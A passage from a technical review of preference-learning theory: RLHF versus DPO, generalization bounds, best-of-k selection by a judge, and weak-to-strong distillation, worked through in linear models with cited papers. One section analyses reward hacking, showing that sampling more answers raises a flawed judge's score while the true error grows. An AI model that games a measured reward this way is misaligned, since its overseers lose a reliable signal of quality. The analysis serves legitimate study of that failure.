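The older, two-stage approach fits a reward model, then trains the policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare this approach with DPO, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization. They judge each method by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy class contains π* | Policy class does not contain π* |
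|---|---|---|
| Reward model can be exact | Equal | Two stages at least as good |
| Reward model cannot be exact | DPO at least as good | Either can win |

The Gaussian example belongs in the upper right cell when the student's variance is fixed and the reward model can be quadratic. The two-stage method learns the true reward and moves the mean to 2, while DPO overshoots to 5.4. If the reward model must also be linear in y, the two-stage method learns the same slope as DPO and ends at 5.4 too. Shi and colleagues prove that the two methods tie whenever the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards.

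Online DPO collects new comparisons on the student's current answers. In the Gaussian model with weak preferences, this corrects the overshoot. Shi and colleagues construct other cases where it brings no improvement, even with a sampling scheme designed to produce one. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network does not remove the error DPO makes when preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model.

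With limited data, the methods can differ even if both could represent the truth. They agree when the reward is linear in features of the whole answer and the policy uses the same features, because both then estimate the same weights. But language models write one token at a time. A reward model only has to score the finished answer, while a policy choosing the first token must also account for the rewards that later tokens are likely to bring. Shi and colleagues study two-token answers in which only k of the d weights for the first token's reward are nonzero. The policy's weights must also include the expected later reward, which depends on the reference model and is generally not sparse, so the policy's weights are generally not sparse either. A sparse prior therefore lets a reward model reach a squared error of order k log d/n, while no estimator for the DPO policy can do better than order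 d/n once n is large compared with d².

Experiments testing these predictions used GPT-2 models with 774 million parameters, with another GPT-2 model as the teacher. The two-stage method beat online DPO when the teacher itself was the reward model and half of the student's layers were frozen, but online DPO did better when the reward model was weak and the student was fully trainable. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model was more accurate than DPO's implied reward when data were scarce. These models are small by current standards, and the teacher was a network rather than people.

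### Generalizing to new questions

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study how well a student trained on n questions answers new ones. The reward is θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of features of the question and answer. The student's policy has the same form as π*, but with adjustable weights in place of θ. Training uses the true rewards, without comparisons or noise.

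The gradient of the training objective equals a covariance matrix times the difference between the true and current weights. The matrix measures how much the features vary across possible answers to the training questions. If the features vary in every direction, the gradient is zero only at the true weights, so the student can recover the teacher exactly from a finite number of questions. Otherwise, the gradient has no component in the directions where the features don't vary, and a student that starts at the reference weights keeps them in those directions. The same happens in noiseless regression with too few examples, except that here the prior is centred at the reference instead of zero.

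The paper proves that, under incomplete coverage, the loss in penalized reward falls roughly as 1/√n, with no explicit dependence on the number of features. It extends the result to gradient methods, although matching this rate takes about n² steps with full gradients and n⁴ with stochastic ones. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the part of any new feature vector outside the training directions shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Isotropic features may not satisfy this when there are fewer training directions than features. The constant in the bound also grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero variance, which is very large for language models. The simulations, with 24 and 32 features, agree with the predicted rate but do not include such unequal variances.

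### How far a pretrained model acts as a prior

The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty preserves fluency and variety, and why a modest number of comparisons can be enough. The reference model, like a prior with a well-chosen centre, is already close to the answer. The Bayesian reading also distinguishes two ways to fail: choosing the wrong reward, and not reaching the policy that the reward and reference define.

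But the reference is a prior over answers, and a common answer may not be a good one. Unlike the prior in ordinary regression, it also stays influential as data accumulate, because the KL penalty applies to every question. For n isotropic questions, it is equivalent to a prior on the weights with variance αs²/S², which narrows as fast as the evidence accumulates. Even with unlimited questions, the student in the example stops at 2 instead of 3 when T = 1. The developer sets that limit by choosing T, and the choice need not reflect any belief about how reliable the reference is.

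Pretraining also fixes the features that preference training can use. Gopalan and colleagues show that, near the reference, the rewards DPO can express are weighted sums of features, where each feature is the derivative of the reference's log probability with respect to one trainable parameter. In the Gaussian model these features are proportional to x(y − μ_ref). If x omits a property of the question that matters to the teacher, preference training cannot recover its effect at any temperature or with any number of comparisons. If a prior only made that effect unlikely, enough comparisons would override it.

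Two reference models that give identical answers, and so are the same prior over answers, could therefore respond differently to the same preference training because their internal features differ. In a simple case, Shi and colleagues' students with and without frozen layers start from the same reference model but can reach different sets of policies. In large language models, the features can also change during preference training, so they restrict the reachable policies less rigidly than in the linear model, though how much less is an empirical question.

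## A judge that selects among sampled answers

Instead of changing the student through preference training, a developer can sample several answers to each question and have a judge, often another language model, pick one. If the judge always picks the answer it scores highest, the method is called best-of-k, where k is the number of samples. Sampling more answers raises the judge's score for the chosen answer, but whether that answer also gets closer to the teacher's depends on the judge.

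Halder and Pehlevan add this step to ordinary Bayesian regression. For a new question x, the trained student draws k answers from its predictive distribution, which is normal with mean m and variance s² = σ² + V, where V is the posterior variance of the prediction. As before, the judge's reward for an answer y is −(y − μ_R)², with μ_R = w_R·x/√d. The judge then selects one of the k answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward/T). Setting the temperature T to zero gives best-of-k, while at a very high temperature the reward has almost no effect on the choice.

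The results depend mainly on how far the student's mean m is from the teacher's answer, Δ_T = m − μ_T, and from the judge's, Δ_R = m − μ_R.

### The error with many samples

As k grows, the distribution of the selected answer approaches the tilted Gaussian policy of the previous section, with the student's predictive distribution in place of the reference model. With t = T/(2s²), its mean is m − Δ_R/(t + 1) and its variance is s²t/(t + 1). The expected squared gap between the selected answer and the teacher's is therefore

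E_sel = (Δ_T − Δ_R/(t + 1))² + s²t/(t + 1).

The first term depends on how far the judge moves the average answer, and the second is the spread that remains after selection. Lowering the temperature always reduces the spread, but it also moves the average answer closer to the judge's.

This section's example uses s² = 1, Δ_T = −0.2 and Δ_R = −2. The teacher's answer is 0.2 above the student's mean and the judge's is 2 above it, so the judge's answer is on the correct side of the mean but much too high.

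| t | Error of the average answer | Remaining spread | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 0 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No selection | 0.04 | 1 | 1.04 |

Halder and Pehlevan obtain their results from a series in 1/t, which also covers finite k:

E_sel = Δ_T² + s² − (C₁/t)(1 − 1/k) + (C₂/t²)(1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k) − …,

with C₁ = 2Δ_TΔ_R + s² and C₂ = C₁ + Δ_R². They give one more term. For unlimited k, expanding the exact formula reproduces all three coefficients. For finite k, a direct expansion confirms the first two terms, but their third term vanishes at k = 2 and the correct one does not, so it is reliable only when k is large.

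The series is accurate only at high temperature. In the example with unlimited samples, its three terms sum to 0.898 at t = 9, where the exact error is 0.900, and to 0.80 at t = 4, where the exact error is 0.84. At t = 1 they sum to −4.8, but a squared error cannot be negative.

### The best temperature

With unlimited samples, the error is a quadratic function of 1/(t + 1), and its minimum is at

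t = 2Δ_R²/C₁ − 1,

provided that C₁ is positive and the result is not negative. In the example this is 3.4, where the error is 0.8375. If the judge's answer were only 1 above the student's mean instead of 2, the best t would be 0.43 and the error 0.55. A better judge therefore calls for a lower temperature.

Halder and Pehlevan use the first two terms of their series to approximate the best t as 2(1 − 2/k)C₂/C₁. For unlimited k, this is always 3 higher than the exact optimum, which makes it 6.4 in the example. The overestimate matters little there, because the error at 6.4 is still only 0.87, but it matters more for a good judge. If the judge agrees perfectly with the teacher, the best temperature is zero, but the approximate formula still gives a t of at least 2.

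Even a very poor judge usually helps a little at a high enough temperature, because weak selection narrows the spread in proportion to 1/t, while the damage from a wrong target is proportional only to 1/t². The exception is when C₁ is negative, which requires the judge and the teacher to be on opposite sides of the student's mean, with 2|Δ_TΔ_R| larger than s². Halder and Pehlevan show that, for any distribution of answers and any measure of loss, weak selection helps exactly when the judge's reward and the loss are negatively correlated across the student's answers. A language model's answers may fail this condition more easily than Gaussian ones, because narrowing their spread need not bring them closer to the truth.

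### More samples and reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when optimization raises a measured reward but makes the outcome worse by the standard that matters. It can happen without any training. The next table uses the same example at T = 0, where the judge always selects the answer closest to its own.

| Samples k | Judge's average score | Error against the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.00 | 1.04 |
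| 2 | −2.74 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −1.89 | 0.95 |
| 10 | −0.53 | 1.90 |
| 100 | −0.02 | 3.15 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.24 |

The judge's score improves with every extra sample, but the error is lowest with two. With two samples, selection usually picks the higher answer, which reduces the error. With a hundred, the student nearly always produces an answer close to the one the judge scores highest, and the error approaches (μ_R − μ_T)², the squared gap between judge and teacher.

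At other temperatures, a simple test shows whether the best k is finite. For large k, the error differs from its many-sample value E_sel(T) by about

−(C/k)(E_sel(T/2) − E_sel(T)).

Here C is the average squared softmax weight divided by the square of the average weight. It equals one when every answer has the same weight and grows as the weight concentrates on a few answers. If halving the temperature would raise the error, the error at finite k approaches its limit from below, so some finite k gives a lower error than unlimited sampling. Otherwise more samples still help when k is large. This happens because a small set of candidates limits how closely the selected answer can match the judge's, which has much the same effect as a higher temperature.

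In the example, the best k is finite when t is below about 5. Halder and Pehlevan estimate this threshold from the first two terms of their series as 3C₂/C₁, which is 9.7 here. The two thresholds agree to leading order only when the judge is far off. The benefit of stopping early can also be very small. At t = 4, the correction is about −0.05/k, compared with an error of 0.84.

At T = 0 the test becomes

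2Δ_R(Δ_R − Δ_T) > s².

The same inequality determines whether the best temperature for unlimited samples is above zero. When it holds, a developer can limit the judge's influence by drawing fewer samples or by raising the temperature. If the student's mean is correct, the inequality holds when the judge's answer is more than 0.71 standard deviations from that mean.

A judge's quality therefore has to be measured relative to the spread of the student's answers. In most of Halder and Pehlevan's simulations, the noise is so small that a judge whose weights are all 0.1% too large would prefer answers about 20 of the student's standard deviations from the teacher's. Best-of-k with this judge would do serious harm, even though the judge would agree almost perfectly with the teacher about which questions have high answers.

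### Why the best judge overshoots

The teacher's own weights are not always the best ones for the judge. At a positive temperature, selection moves the average answer only a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way from the student's mean to the judge's answer. To bring the average exactly to the teacher's answer, the judge has to aim beyond it:

μ_R = μ_T − tΔ_T.

The student's prior makes this correction predictable, because shrinkage towards zero removes on average a fraction R/(S² + R) of each weight, where R is the renormalized ridge. The best judge with unlimited samples therefore has the weights

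w_R = (1 + tR/(S² + R)) w_T.

For finite k, Halder and Pehlevan multiply the correction by k/(k − 2). In their simulations with 50 samples, the error was lowest at about the predicted overshoot. The correction disappears at T = 0, where selection moves the answer all the way to the judge's, and when the student's mean has no systematic error.

The gain from overshooting is modest in the example. At t = 4, a judge that agrees with the teacher gives an error of 0.83, and the best overshooting judge, whose answer is 1 above the student's mean, gives 0.80. All of that remaining error is spread, which no choice of judge can remove at that temperature.

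When the input variances are equal, the best judge is a rescaled copy of the teacher. When they are unequal, the best judge gives extra weight to the directions the student has learned least well. The student misses a fraction R/(λ + R) of each weight, which is larger in directions with low variance λ. With R = 0.2, t = 1 and the earlier variances of 1.8 and 0.2, the best judge raises the teacher's weights by 10 per cent in the strong directions and by 50 per cent in the weak ones.

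To build such a judge, the developer would have to know the student's systematic errors. Halder and Pehlevan suggest that an auxiliary classifier could identify a language model's weaknesses and determine which questions a reward model should evaluate, but they leave this to future work.

### Best-of-k with a perfect judge

If the judge agrees with the teacher, T = 0 is the best temperature and more samples always help. The rate follows from the density f of the student's answers at the teacher's answer. A single sample falls within a small distance r of the target with probability 2fr. The probability that all k samples miss is then about exp(−2fkr), so the distance from the target to the closest sample follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(2fk). Its mean square is 1/(2f²k²). Inserting the normal density gives

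E_sel = πs² exp(Δ_T²/s²)/k².

Halder and Pehlevan derive this law from extreme value theory. Doubling the number of samples cuts the error to a quarter. In the example, a hundred samples reduce it from 1.04 to about 0.0003. The exponential factor increases the number of samples a poorly centred student needs, since f falls quickly in the tails. For the same error, a student whose mean is two standard deviations from the teacher's answer needs 7.4 times as many samples as a perfectly centred student, and one whose mean is three standard deviations away needs 90 times as many.

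Across questions, Δ_T is normally distributed with a variance of E, the ordinary generalization error of the student's mean. Averaging over questions multiplies πs²/k² by

1/√(1 − 2E/s²),

if E is below s²/2. Halder and Pehlevan use a version of this formula to compare more samples with more training data. They approximate s² by σ² and count only the squared shrinkage in E. Write q for the ratio of squared shrinkage to σ². When data are plentiful, a 1 per cent increase in k then lowers the error by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in n lowers it by 2q/(1 − 2q) per cent.

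In the paper's main simulation settings, q is about 0.04, so doubling k lowers the error by 75 per cent and doubling n lowers it by about 3 per cent. Increasing the number of samples k has the larger effect as long as q is below one third. With S² = 1 and a teacher of squared length d, this means R² < σ²/3. The paper gives the condition as R² < σ², which is too loose if taken literally.

The advantage shrinks when the scores are noisier, because the student then relies more on its prior and q grows in proportion to σ². The advantage also depends on a perfect judge and a low temperature. In simulations at a higher temperature, Halder and Pehlevan find that adding training data helps more than adding samples. Both comparisons concern equal proportional increases, not equal costs, and a developer pays for training data once but for additional samples on every question.

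Much of the gain from selection comes from removing noise that sampling introduced. The variance s² includes σ², the noise in the rater's recorded scores, so every sampled answer reproduces the rater's inconsistency. A student that reported its mean would have an error of Δ_T², which is 0.04 in the example and lower than every total in the two tables above. Even with a perfect judge, best-of-k needs eight samples to beat it. More data help so little in the comparison because they improve the mean but cannot remove the noise that the student adds to each answer. Language models usually cannot report a mean, since essays cannot be averaged. For questions with short answers, taking the most common answer serves a similar purpose.

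### Noise in the student's mean

Halder and Pehlevan's formulas leave out the noise in the student's posterior mean. This noise has variance σ²g/(1 − g), where g is the feedback strength, or σ²α/(1 − α) with a flat prior. They calculate the variance correctly in an appendix, then drop it because they take σ to be small.

This step requires a small α, and small noise alone does not justify it. Their condition keeps the omitted variance small compared with one, which is roughly the scale of the teacher's answers. But the errors they study are of order σ² or smaller, and for a given α the omitted term is a fixed fraction of σ² however small σ becomes. At a thousand examples per feature, the term is 0.1 per cent of σ². With a flat prior and two examples per feature, it equals σ².

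The omission also affects the best-of-k law. For a student with a flat prior, E/s² equals α, so the averaged law contains a factor 1/√(1 − 2α) that the simplified version leaves out. The factor is 1.12 at ten examples per feature. At two examples per feature it is infinite, so the average error no longer falls as 1/k².

Most of the published simulations avoid this problem because they have many examples per feature. The many examples also limit the effect of their very narrow prior, which shifts the student's answers by only about a fifth of σ. Yet this small shift fully accounts for the overshoot result in these simulations. With a prior of the correct width, the shift would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of σ, and the best judge would be indistinguishable from the teacher.

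Some further simulations use at least as many features as examples. The error follows a different pattern there, but extra samples still reduce it for a wide range of judges. In most of the simulations the judge is a rescaled teacher, so its mistakes point in the same direction as the student's shrinkage. When a language model is the judge, its mistakes may not be related in this way to those of the model it grades.

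### Tests on language models

Halder and Pehlevan test the predictions on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They generate answers with six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Each prompt contains eight worked examples and an instruction to give the reasoning followed by a number. The error is the probability that the softmax rule does not select a correct final answer.

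The experiments use two judges. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general language model, scores each whole solution from 0 to 10. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. Selecting answers with the Qwen model raised Llama's accuracy from 77 to 87 per cent, while selecting with Mistral raised it by only 1 percentage point.

With Mistral as the judge, Llama's error is lowest at a finite number of samples k and an intermediate selection temperature T, as the linear model predicts for a poor judge. Halder and Pehlevan credit earlier studies with finding the best k in language models but describe the best temperature as a new observation. They plot the minima but do not state the values of k and T. When they replace Mistral's short prompt with more detailed instructions, the best temperature falls, consistent with the formula above, and the best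 k hardly changes. With the process reward model as the judge and a low temperature, the error falls almost steadily with more samples.

The evidence for a finite best k is weaker than the evidence for the 10-point gain from the better judge. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so an accuracy near 77 per cent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is as large as the gain with Mistral. Comparing different values of k on the same problems reduces this uncertainty, but a shallow minimum could still be due to chance. The comparison of the two prompts uses a single set of answers from Llama.

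One published example shows how a judge can depart from the experiment's standard of correctness. A sampled solution about selling duck eggs multiplies 9 by 2, writes 20, and then gives 18 as its final answer. The experiment counts this as a success because the final answer is correct. Mistral gave it 0 with the short prompt and 5 with the detailed one. Marking down faulty reasoning is sensible for many purposes, but here it makes the judge's reward differ from the teacher's. A process reward model that heavily penalizes errors in individual steps could have the same problem.

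### The coverage exponent

The process reward model is close to the perfect judge of the theory, so Halder and Pehlevan use it to test the best-of-k law. The errors of several models fall roughly as a power of k, but far more slowly than 1/k². In their conference slides, they report fitted exponents of 0.187 for the Llama model and 0.063 for the DeepSeek model, against 2 in the linear model. Halving the error takes 1.4 times as many samples in the linear model, but under the fitted laws it would take about 40 times as many for Llama and about 60,000 times as many for DeepSeek.

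They reconcile the numbers with a coverage exponent β. Suppose that the density of sampled answers at a small distance u from the target is proportional to |u|^β, instead of having a positive value at the target. The chance that one sample lands within r is then proportional to r^(β+1). The closest of k samples is typically at the distance where this chance is about 1/k, so its squared distance falls as

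k^(−2/(1 + β)).

A normal distribution has β = 0, so the exponent is again 2. If the judge's target is wrong, β describes the density near that target, and the error still approaches the floor (μ_R − μ_T)².

The derivation is correct, but its application to the language models does not test it. The values in the slides, β ≈ 10 for Llama and β ≈ 31 for DeepSeek, come from setting 2/(1 + β) equal to the fitted exponents, and any exponent between 0 and 2 corresponds to some β. A test would estimate β from the distribution of sampled answers, then use it to predict how the error falls with k.

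The values of β are also hard to interpret. When β = 10, halving the distance from the target makes a sample about 2,000 times less likely to land that close. When β = 31, it makes it about 4 billion times less likely. The formula measures squared distance to a target, while an answer to a GSM8K problem is either right or wrong. If a model answers a given problem correctly with probability p, a perfect judge fails only when all k samples are wrong. The probability of this is (1 − p)^k, which declines exponentially with k rather than as a power law.

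A power law can still appear in the average over problems. If the share of problems with a success probability below p is proportional to p^a for small p, the average error falls as k^(−a). An exponent of 0.187 would mean that many problems are nearly hopeless for the model, because lowering p tenfold would reduce the share of problems below it by only 35 per cent. With an exponent of 0.063, the reduction would be 14 per cent. The exponent then describes how difficulty varies between problems and does not require an unusual distribution of answers to a single problem.

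The Gaussian model has the same mechanism, even with β = 0. If the student's mean on a question is D standard deviations from the teacher's answer, it takes on the order of exp(D²/2) samples before one lands close to that answer. After k samples, the unsolved questions are those with D above about √(2 log k). Their share falls roughly as k^(−s²/E), so the average error falls at this rate whenever E is larger than s²/2. The student with a narrow prior in the earlier example had an error of 0.42 and a predictive variance of 0.31, including the noise, so its exponent would be about 0.74 even with a perfect judge. Overconfidence therefore slows the improvement from best-of-k, because the student rarely samples answers far enough from its own mean to reach the teacher's.

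Exponents of 0.187 and 0.063 would correspond to typical errors of 2.3 and 4 times the student's own spread. These numbers are refits too, but the explanation can be tested. The language models generated their answers at a temperature of 0.2, which makes repeated samples similar. If this narrow sampling is responsible, a higher temperature should make the error fall faster with k, at least until individual answers become too unreliable.

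### Limiting a poor judge

Other work on selecting answers limits the judge by using agreement among the samples. Halder and Pehlevan cite a 2025 method by Di and colleagues that keeps only answers that occur often enough to be plausible, then uses the reward to choose among them. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who analyse selection by agreement alone and compare the number of samples that different methods need.

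The linear model shows why agreement between samples helps. Halder and Pehlevan sketch a version in which an answer earns extra reward for being close to the other samples. For Gaussian answers, this reward is approximately quadratic and highest at the student's mean, m. Adding it to the judge's reward moves the preferred answer from μ_R towards m and lowers the effective temperature. In the example at T = 0, weighting the two rewards equally reduces the error with unlimited samples from 3.24 to 0.64. Selecting by agreement alone reduces it to 0.04, the error of the student's mean.

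A filter in the style of Di and colleagues has a similar effect. Suppose it keeps the half of the answers closest to the student's mean, which are those within 0.67 standard deviations. The judge in the example rates an answer of 2 highest, but the filter removes every answer above 0.67. The error is therefore at most about 0.22 with unlimited samples at T = 0, compared with 3.24 without a filter. The developer doesn't need to know how wrong the judge is to use this filter.

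Both methods rely on the student's mean being close to the teacher's answer. If the teacher's answer is two standard deviations from that mean, the same filter removes every sampled answer near the teacher's. The error then cannot fall below 1.76, even with a perfect judge and unlimited samples. Under the same conditions, best-of-k without the filter would bring the error to zero.

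## When the teacher is itself a flawed model

So far, we have defined the teacher's weights as the correct ones. In practice, the labels often come from a model that learned from limited, noisy data. In this section, the true weight vector w_* has squared length d, and the teacher's weights w_T are an imperfect estimate of it. The student's training labels all come from the teacher, but we measure its error against w_*.

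A student that outperforms its flawed teacher shows weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, using a weak model that supervises a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on those labels. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) reports that the resulting model performed about as well as GPT-3.5. The linear model shows which of a teacher's errors a student can remove and what the student needs to know to remove them.

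### Correcting the teacher's scale

Suppose the inputs have variance one in every direction and the teacher labels an unlimited number of them. The sample covariance then equals the true covariance, and a ridge student learns the weights c·w_T, with c = 1/(1 + R̂). This assumes that the developer holds R̂ fixed as the data grow, as with the KL penalty in preference training. With an ordinary Gaussian prior, R̂ would fall to zero and the student would copy the teacher.

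Write the teacher's weights as w_* + e, where the errors e have mean square v and are uncorrelated with the truth. The student's error is

(1 − c)² + c²v.

The first term is the part of the truth that the student shrinks away, and the second is what remains of the teacher's error. The sum is lowest at c = 1/(1 + v), or R̂ = v, where it equals

v/(1 + v).

The flat-prior student with two examples per feature had an error of 0.25. If it becomes the teacher, its own student does best by multiplying every weight by 0.8, which lowers the error to 0.20.

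The student adds the shrinkage that its teacher lacked, but this doesn't change the direction of the weight vector. The student therefore ranks any set of answers exactly as the teacher does, and the improvement does not carry over to preferences. The shrinkage also achieves only part of the error reduction that a matched prior would have given the teacher, whose error would then have been 0.175. A matched prior shrinks the weights most in the directions that the teacher's examples sampled badly, and the student cannot infer those directions from w_T.

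The next table compares three teachers, each with two examples per feature and a noise variance of 0.25.

| Teacher's prior | Teacher's error | Best ridge student | Best rescaling of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Matched | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Narrow (γ² = 0.1) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The matched teacher's weights already have the right scale, but the narrow teacher's weights are too small, and a ridge student can only shrink them further.

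*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves the general rule for equal variances. A ridge student can beat a ridge teacher only if the teacher's penalty is below ασ², the value a matched prior implies. When it is, and the student has more teacher-labelled inputs than features, a small enough student penalty always helps. With two such inputs per feature, the best error in the example is 0.22 instead of 0.20.

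When there are fewer inputs than features, the student recovers only part of what its teacher learned. Moniri and Hassani's error formula implies that the student of a flat-prior teacher can then have a lower error than its teacher only if the teacher's error is above one third. This threshold rises towards one as the number of inputs falls. The condition printed in their theorem is inconsistent with the formula, because it would allow such a student to outperform a nearly perfect teacher.

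### Mixing the two models' predictions

A student that shrinks too much can still be useful, because comparing it with the teacher shows what shrinkage does. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, train a ridge student on a teacher's predictions for fresh inputs and then combine the two models' predictions as

(1 − ξ) × teacher + ξ × student.

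The mixing weight ξ can be negative or larger than one. Let A be the teacher's mean squared error, C the average product of the teacher's and student's errors, and D the mean squared difference between their predictions. The best weight is ξ = (A − C)/D, which gives a mean squared error (A − C)²/D lower than the teacher's.

With equal variances, the best mix beats the teacher unless the teacher's ridge is ασ², whatever ridge the student uses. In the example with the narrow prior, the teacher's weights are about half the size that would minimize the error. If the student halves them again, the best ξ is about −1.8, and the mix nearly doubles the teacher's weights, lowering the error from 0.42 to 0.25. With unlimited inputs, the mix still only rescales the teacher's weights, so their direction stays wrong.

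Dang and colleagues show that when variances are unequal, mixing can generally improve even a teacher whose ridge penalty was tuned for the lowest error. This improvement is possible even with fresh inputs from an isotropic distribution that differs from the teacher's training data. The student then still mostly rescales the teacher's weights, which can help because, with unequal variances, the best ridge penalty need not give the weights the best overall scale.

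The developer has to choose ξ, but the teacher's predictions contain no information about which value is best. The best ξ would be zero if the teacher were exactly right and one if the student were, and the developer would see the same unlabelled inputs and predictions in both cases. A small set of correctly labelled examples is enough to choose ξ without retraining.

Dang and colleagues test the method on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They corrupt 20 per cent of the labels and train only a linear layer on the fixed features of an image network. With a ridge penalty of 0.01, the teacher classifies 54.0 per cent of test images correctly, its student 57.3 per cent and the mix 57.4 per cent. The teacher does best with a penalty of 0.1, at 57.7 per cent. At that penalty its student reaches only 47.3 per cent, but the mix reaches 59.0 per cent with ξ = −17.8. The linear theory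 predicts this pattern, in which the student improves on an under-regularized teacher, and the mix gives the student a negative weight when the teacher has enough regularization or too much.

For two classes, they also prove that some mix can recover every correct label from a teacher that is wrong almost half the time. The proof assumes that all examples of one class are equally similar to each other and have nothing in common with examples of the other class. Label errors then average out within each class, which would be much harder if the classes overlapped.

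### A student with a better prior

To change the direction of the teacher's weights, the student must shrink them more along some directions than others. Moniri and Hassani use a penalty that almost vanishes along one chosen direction, which is equivalent to a prior with very large variance along that direction. Earlier training on a related task produced a similar prior in Lauditi and colleagues' linear networks. Let ζ be the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and the true weights.

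The student keeps the teacher's weight along the chosen direction, where the teacher's noise is negligible because it is only one direction among d. It can then shrink the others more strongly, since less of the truth lies there. For the flat-prior teacher and unlimited inputs, the best error is

v(1 − ζ²)/(1 − ζ² + v).

At ζ = 0.8 the error falls from 0.25 to 0.148, compared with 0.20 for the plain ridge student. Even when the teacher has a matched prior, the error falls from 0.175 to 0.153. The advantage comes entirely from information built into the student before it is trained on any labels. Moniri and Hassani interpret that information as the result of pretraining, and check their formulas in simulations with 500 features.

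They also analyse a nonlinear case in which the truth depends on two directions, only the easier of which can be found in one step of gradient descent. The teacher learns only this easy direction. A student that already has the hard direction from pretraining can learn the easy one from the teacher in a single step and retain both, but longer training on the teacher's labels could make it forget the hard one.

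Unequal input variances can change the direction of the weight vector too, even with an ordinary ridge. With the earlier variances of 1.8 and 0.2, a flat-prior teacher whose error is again 0.25 has the same prediction error in every direction, so its weights are much less reliable in the weak directions. A student with R̂ = 0.25 keeps 88 per cent of the teacher's weight in each strong direction and 44 per cent in each weak one. If the true weights are equally large in every direction, the student's error is 0.165, below the limit of 0.20 for equal variances.

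This gain again depends on the truth matching the student's prior. If the truth uses only the weak directions, the best ridge student has an error of 0.18, compared with 0.11 from rescaling all of the teacher's weights by the same factor. The ridge student does worse because the ridge shrinks exactly the weights that the truth uses.

### Features the student does not share

A student can also lack the features that lead its teacher to make mistakes. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recognizing a car's make from either its logo or its overall design. A teacher that relies on the design makes errors that depend on the design's details. For a student that uses only the logo, those errors act like random noise in the labels and average out.

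In their linear model the teacher has d_T features and learns from n noisy labels. The student has d_S features and learns without a ridge from N teacher-labelled inputs. The two sets of features overlap in h dimensions, where partly overlapping directions count as fractions. For Gaussian features, the teacher's variance is

σ²d_T/(n − d_T − 1),

and the student's is

σ²[h + (d_S/N)(d_T − h)]/(n − d_T − 1).

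The student inherits all of the teacher's noise in the dimensions they share, however many inputs the teacher labels. In the teacher's other dimensions, the noise is multiplied by d_S/N. With 200 teacher features, d_S = 100 student features and N = 1,000 teacher-labelled inputs, the student has 15 per cent of the teacher's variance if they share 10 dimensions and 51 per cent if they share 90.

The result does not need isotropic features, because the input variances do not appear in these formulas. The student's prior must, however, exclude directions in which the teacher errs without excluding the truth. Dong and colleagues assume that both models can represent the truth almost perfectly. In a Gaussian model, this means that the truth must lie close to the shared dimensions, because two uncorrelated sets of features cannot both predict the same thing. A large discrepancy between the models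 therefore helps only if they share the dimensions that matter for predicting the truth.

Their synthetic tests agree with the formulas, but are weak evidence about the balance between noise and signal in a real task. The true function in these tests has a variance of only about 0.0003, compared with a noise variance of 0.01 in the main tests, so the tests mostly measure how noise passes from teacher to student. When they lower the noise until it no longer dominates, the student can fail to beat its teacher. Once the teacher's n true labels are plentiful, training the stronger model directly on them works better.

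Dong and colleagues ran a test on about 24,000 photographs of faces labelled with the person's age. The student is a linear layer on the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and the teachers use features from five image classifiers of different sizes. They report that the student gains more when its features overlap less with the teacher's. They also cite a concurrent study by Goel and colleagues, which finds a strong negative correlation between the student's gain and its similarity to the teacher.

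### When flawed labels beat correct ones

Ildiz and colleagues ask whether the student does better with the teacher's labels than it would with correct ones, rather than whether it beats its teacher. Their student is trained without a ridge penalty and on fewer examples than features.

Let f = λ/(λ + R) be the fraction of a weight that the student recovers in a direction with variance λ, and g the feedback strength from the earlier sections. The teacher that gives the student the lowest error has, in that direction, the true weight divided by

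f + [g/(1 − g)](1 − f)²/f.

Exaggerating the weights helps make up for the student recovering only a fraction f of each one. But whatever the student fails to learn about one weight acts as noise when the student fits the others, and exaggeration increases this noise. The best teacher therefore exaggerates the weights where f is above g and reduces the rest.

In the earlier noiseless example with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, f is 0.75 in the strong directions and 0.25 in the weak ones, and g is 0.625. The best teacher raises the strong weights by 12.5 per cent and cuts the weak ones to a quarter. If the true weights are all the same size, this lowers the student's error from 0.30 to 0.23. A teacher that has the correct strong weights but ignores the weak directions lowers it to 0.25. The best judge in the previous section instead gave the weak directions the most extra weight, which adds no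 noise to the fit because a judge acts after training.

The student does not surpass these teachers. The teacher that ignores the weak directions has an error of only 0.10. Building either teacher requires knowing the true weights. If the true weights are independent normal draws, no method given only correct labels could achieve an average error below 0.30 here, because the flat prior makes the same predictions as the matched one when there is no noise.

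The effect depends on unequal variances. If the variances are equal, f equals g, the divisor is one, and the ground truth is the best teacher. The ground truth is also the best teacher when the student has more examples than features, whatever the variances.

If the features' variances and their contributions to the truth follow power laws, the best flawed teacher lowers the error by a constant factor but does not change the exponent of the scaling law. When the k-th variance is k^−1.5, a teacher that can only keep or drop features should drop those beyond about k = 1.1n, where n is the student's sample size. The best such teacher therefore keeps fewer features when the student has less data.

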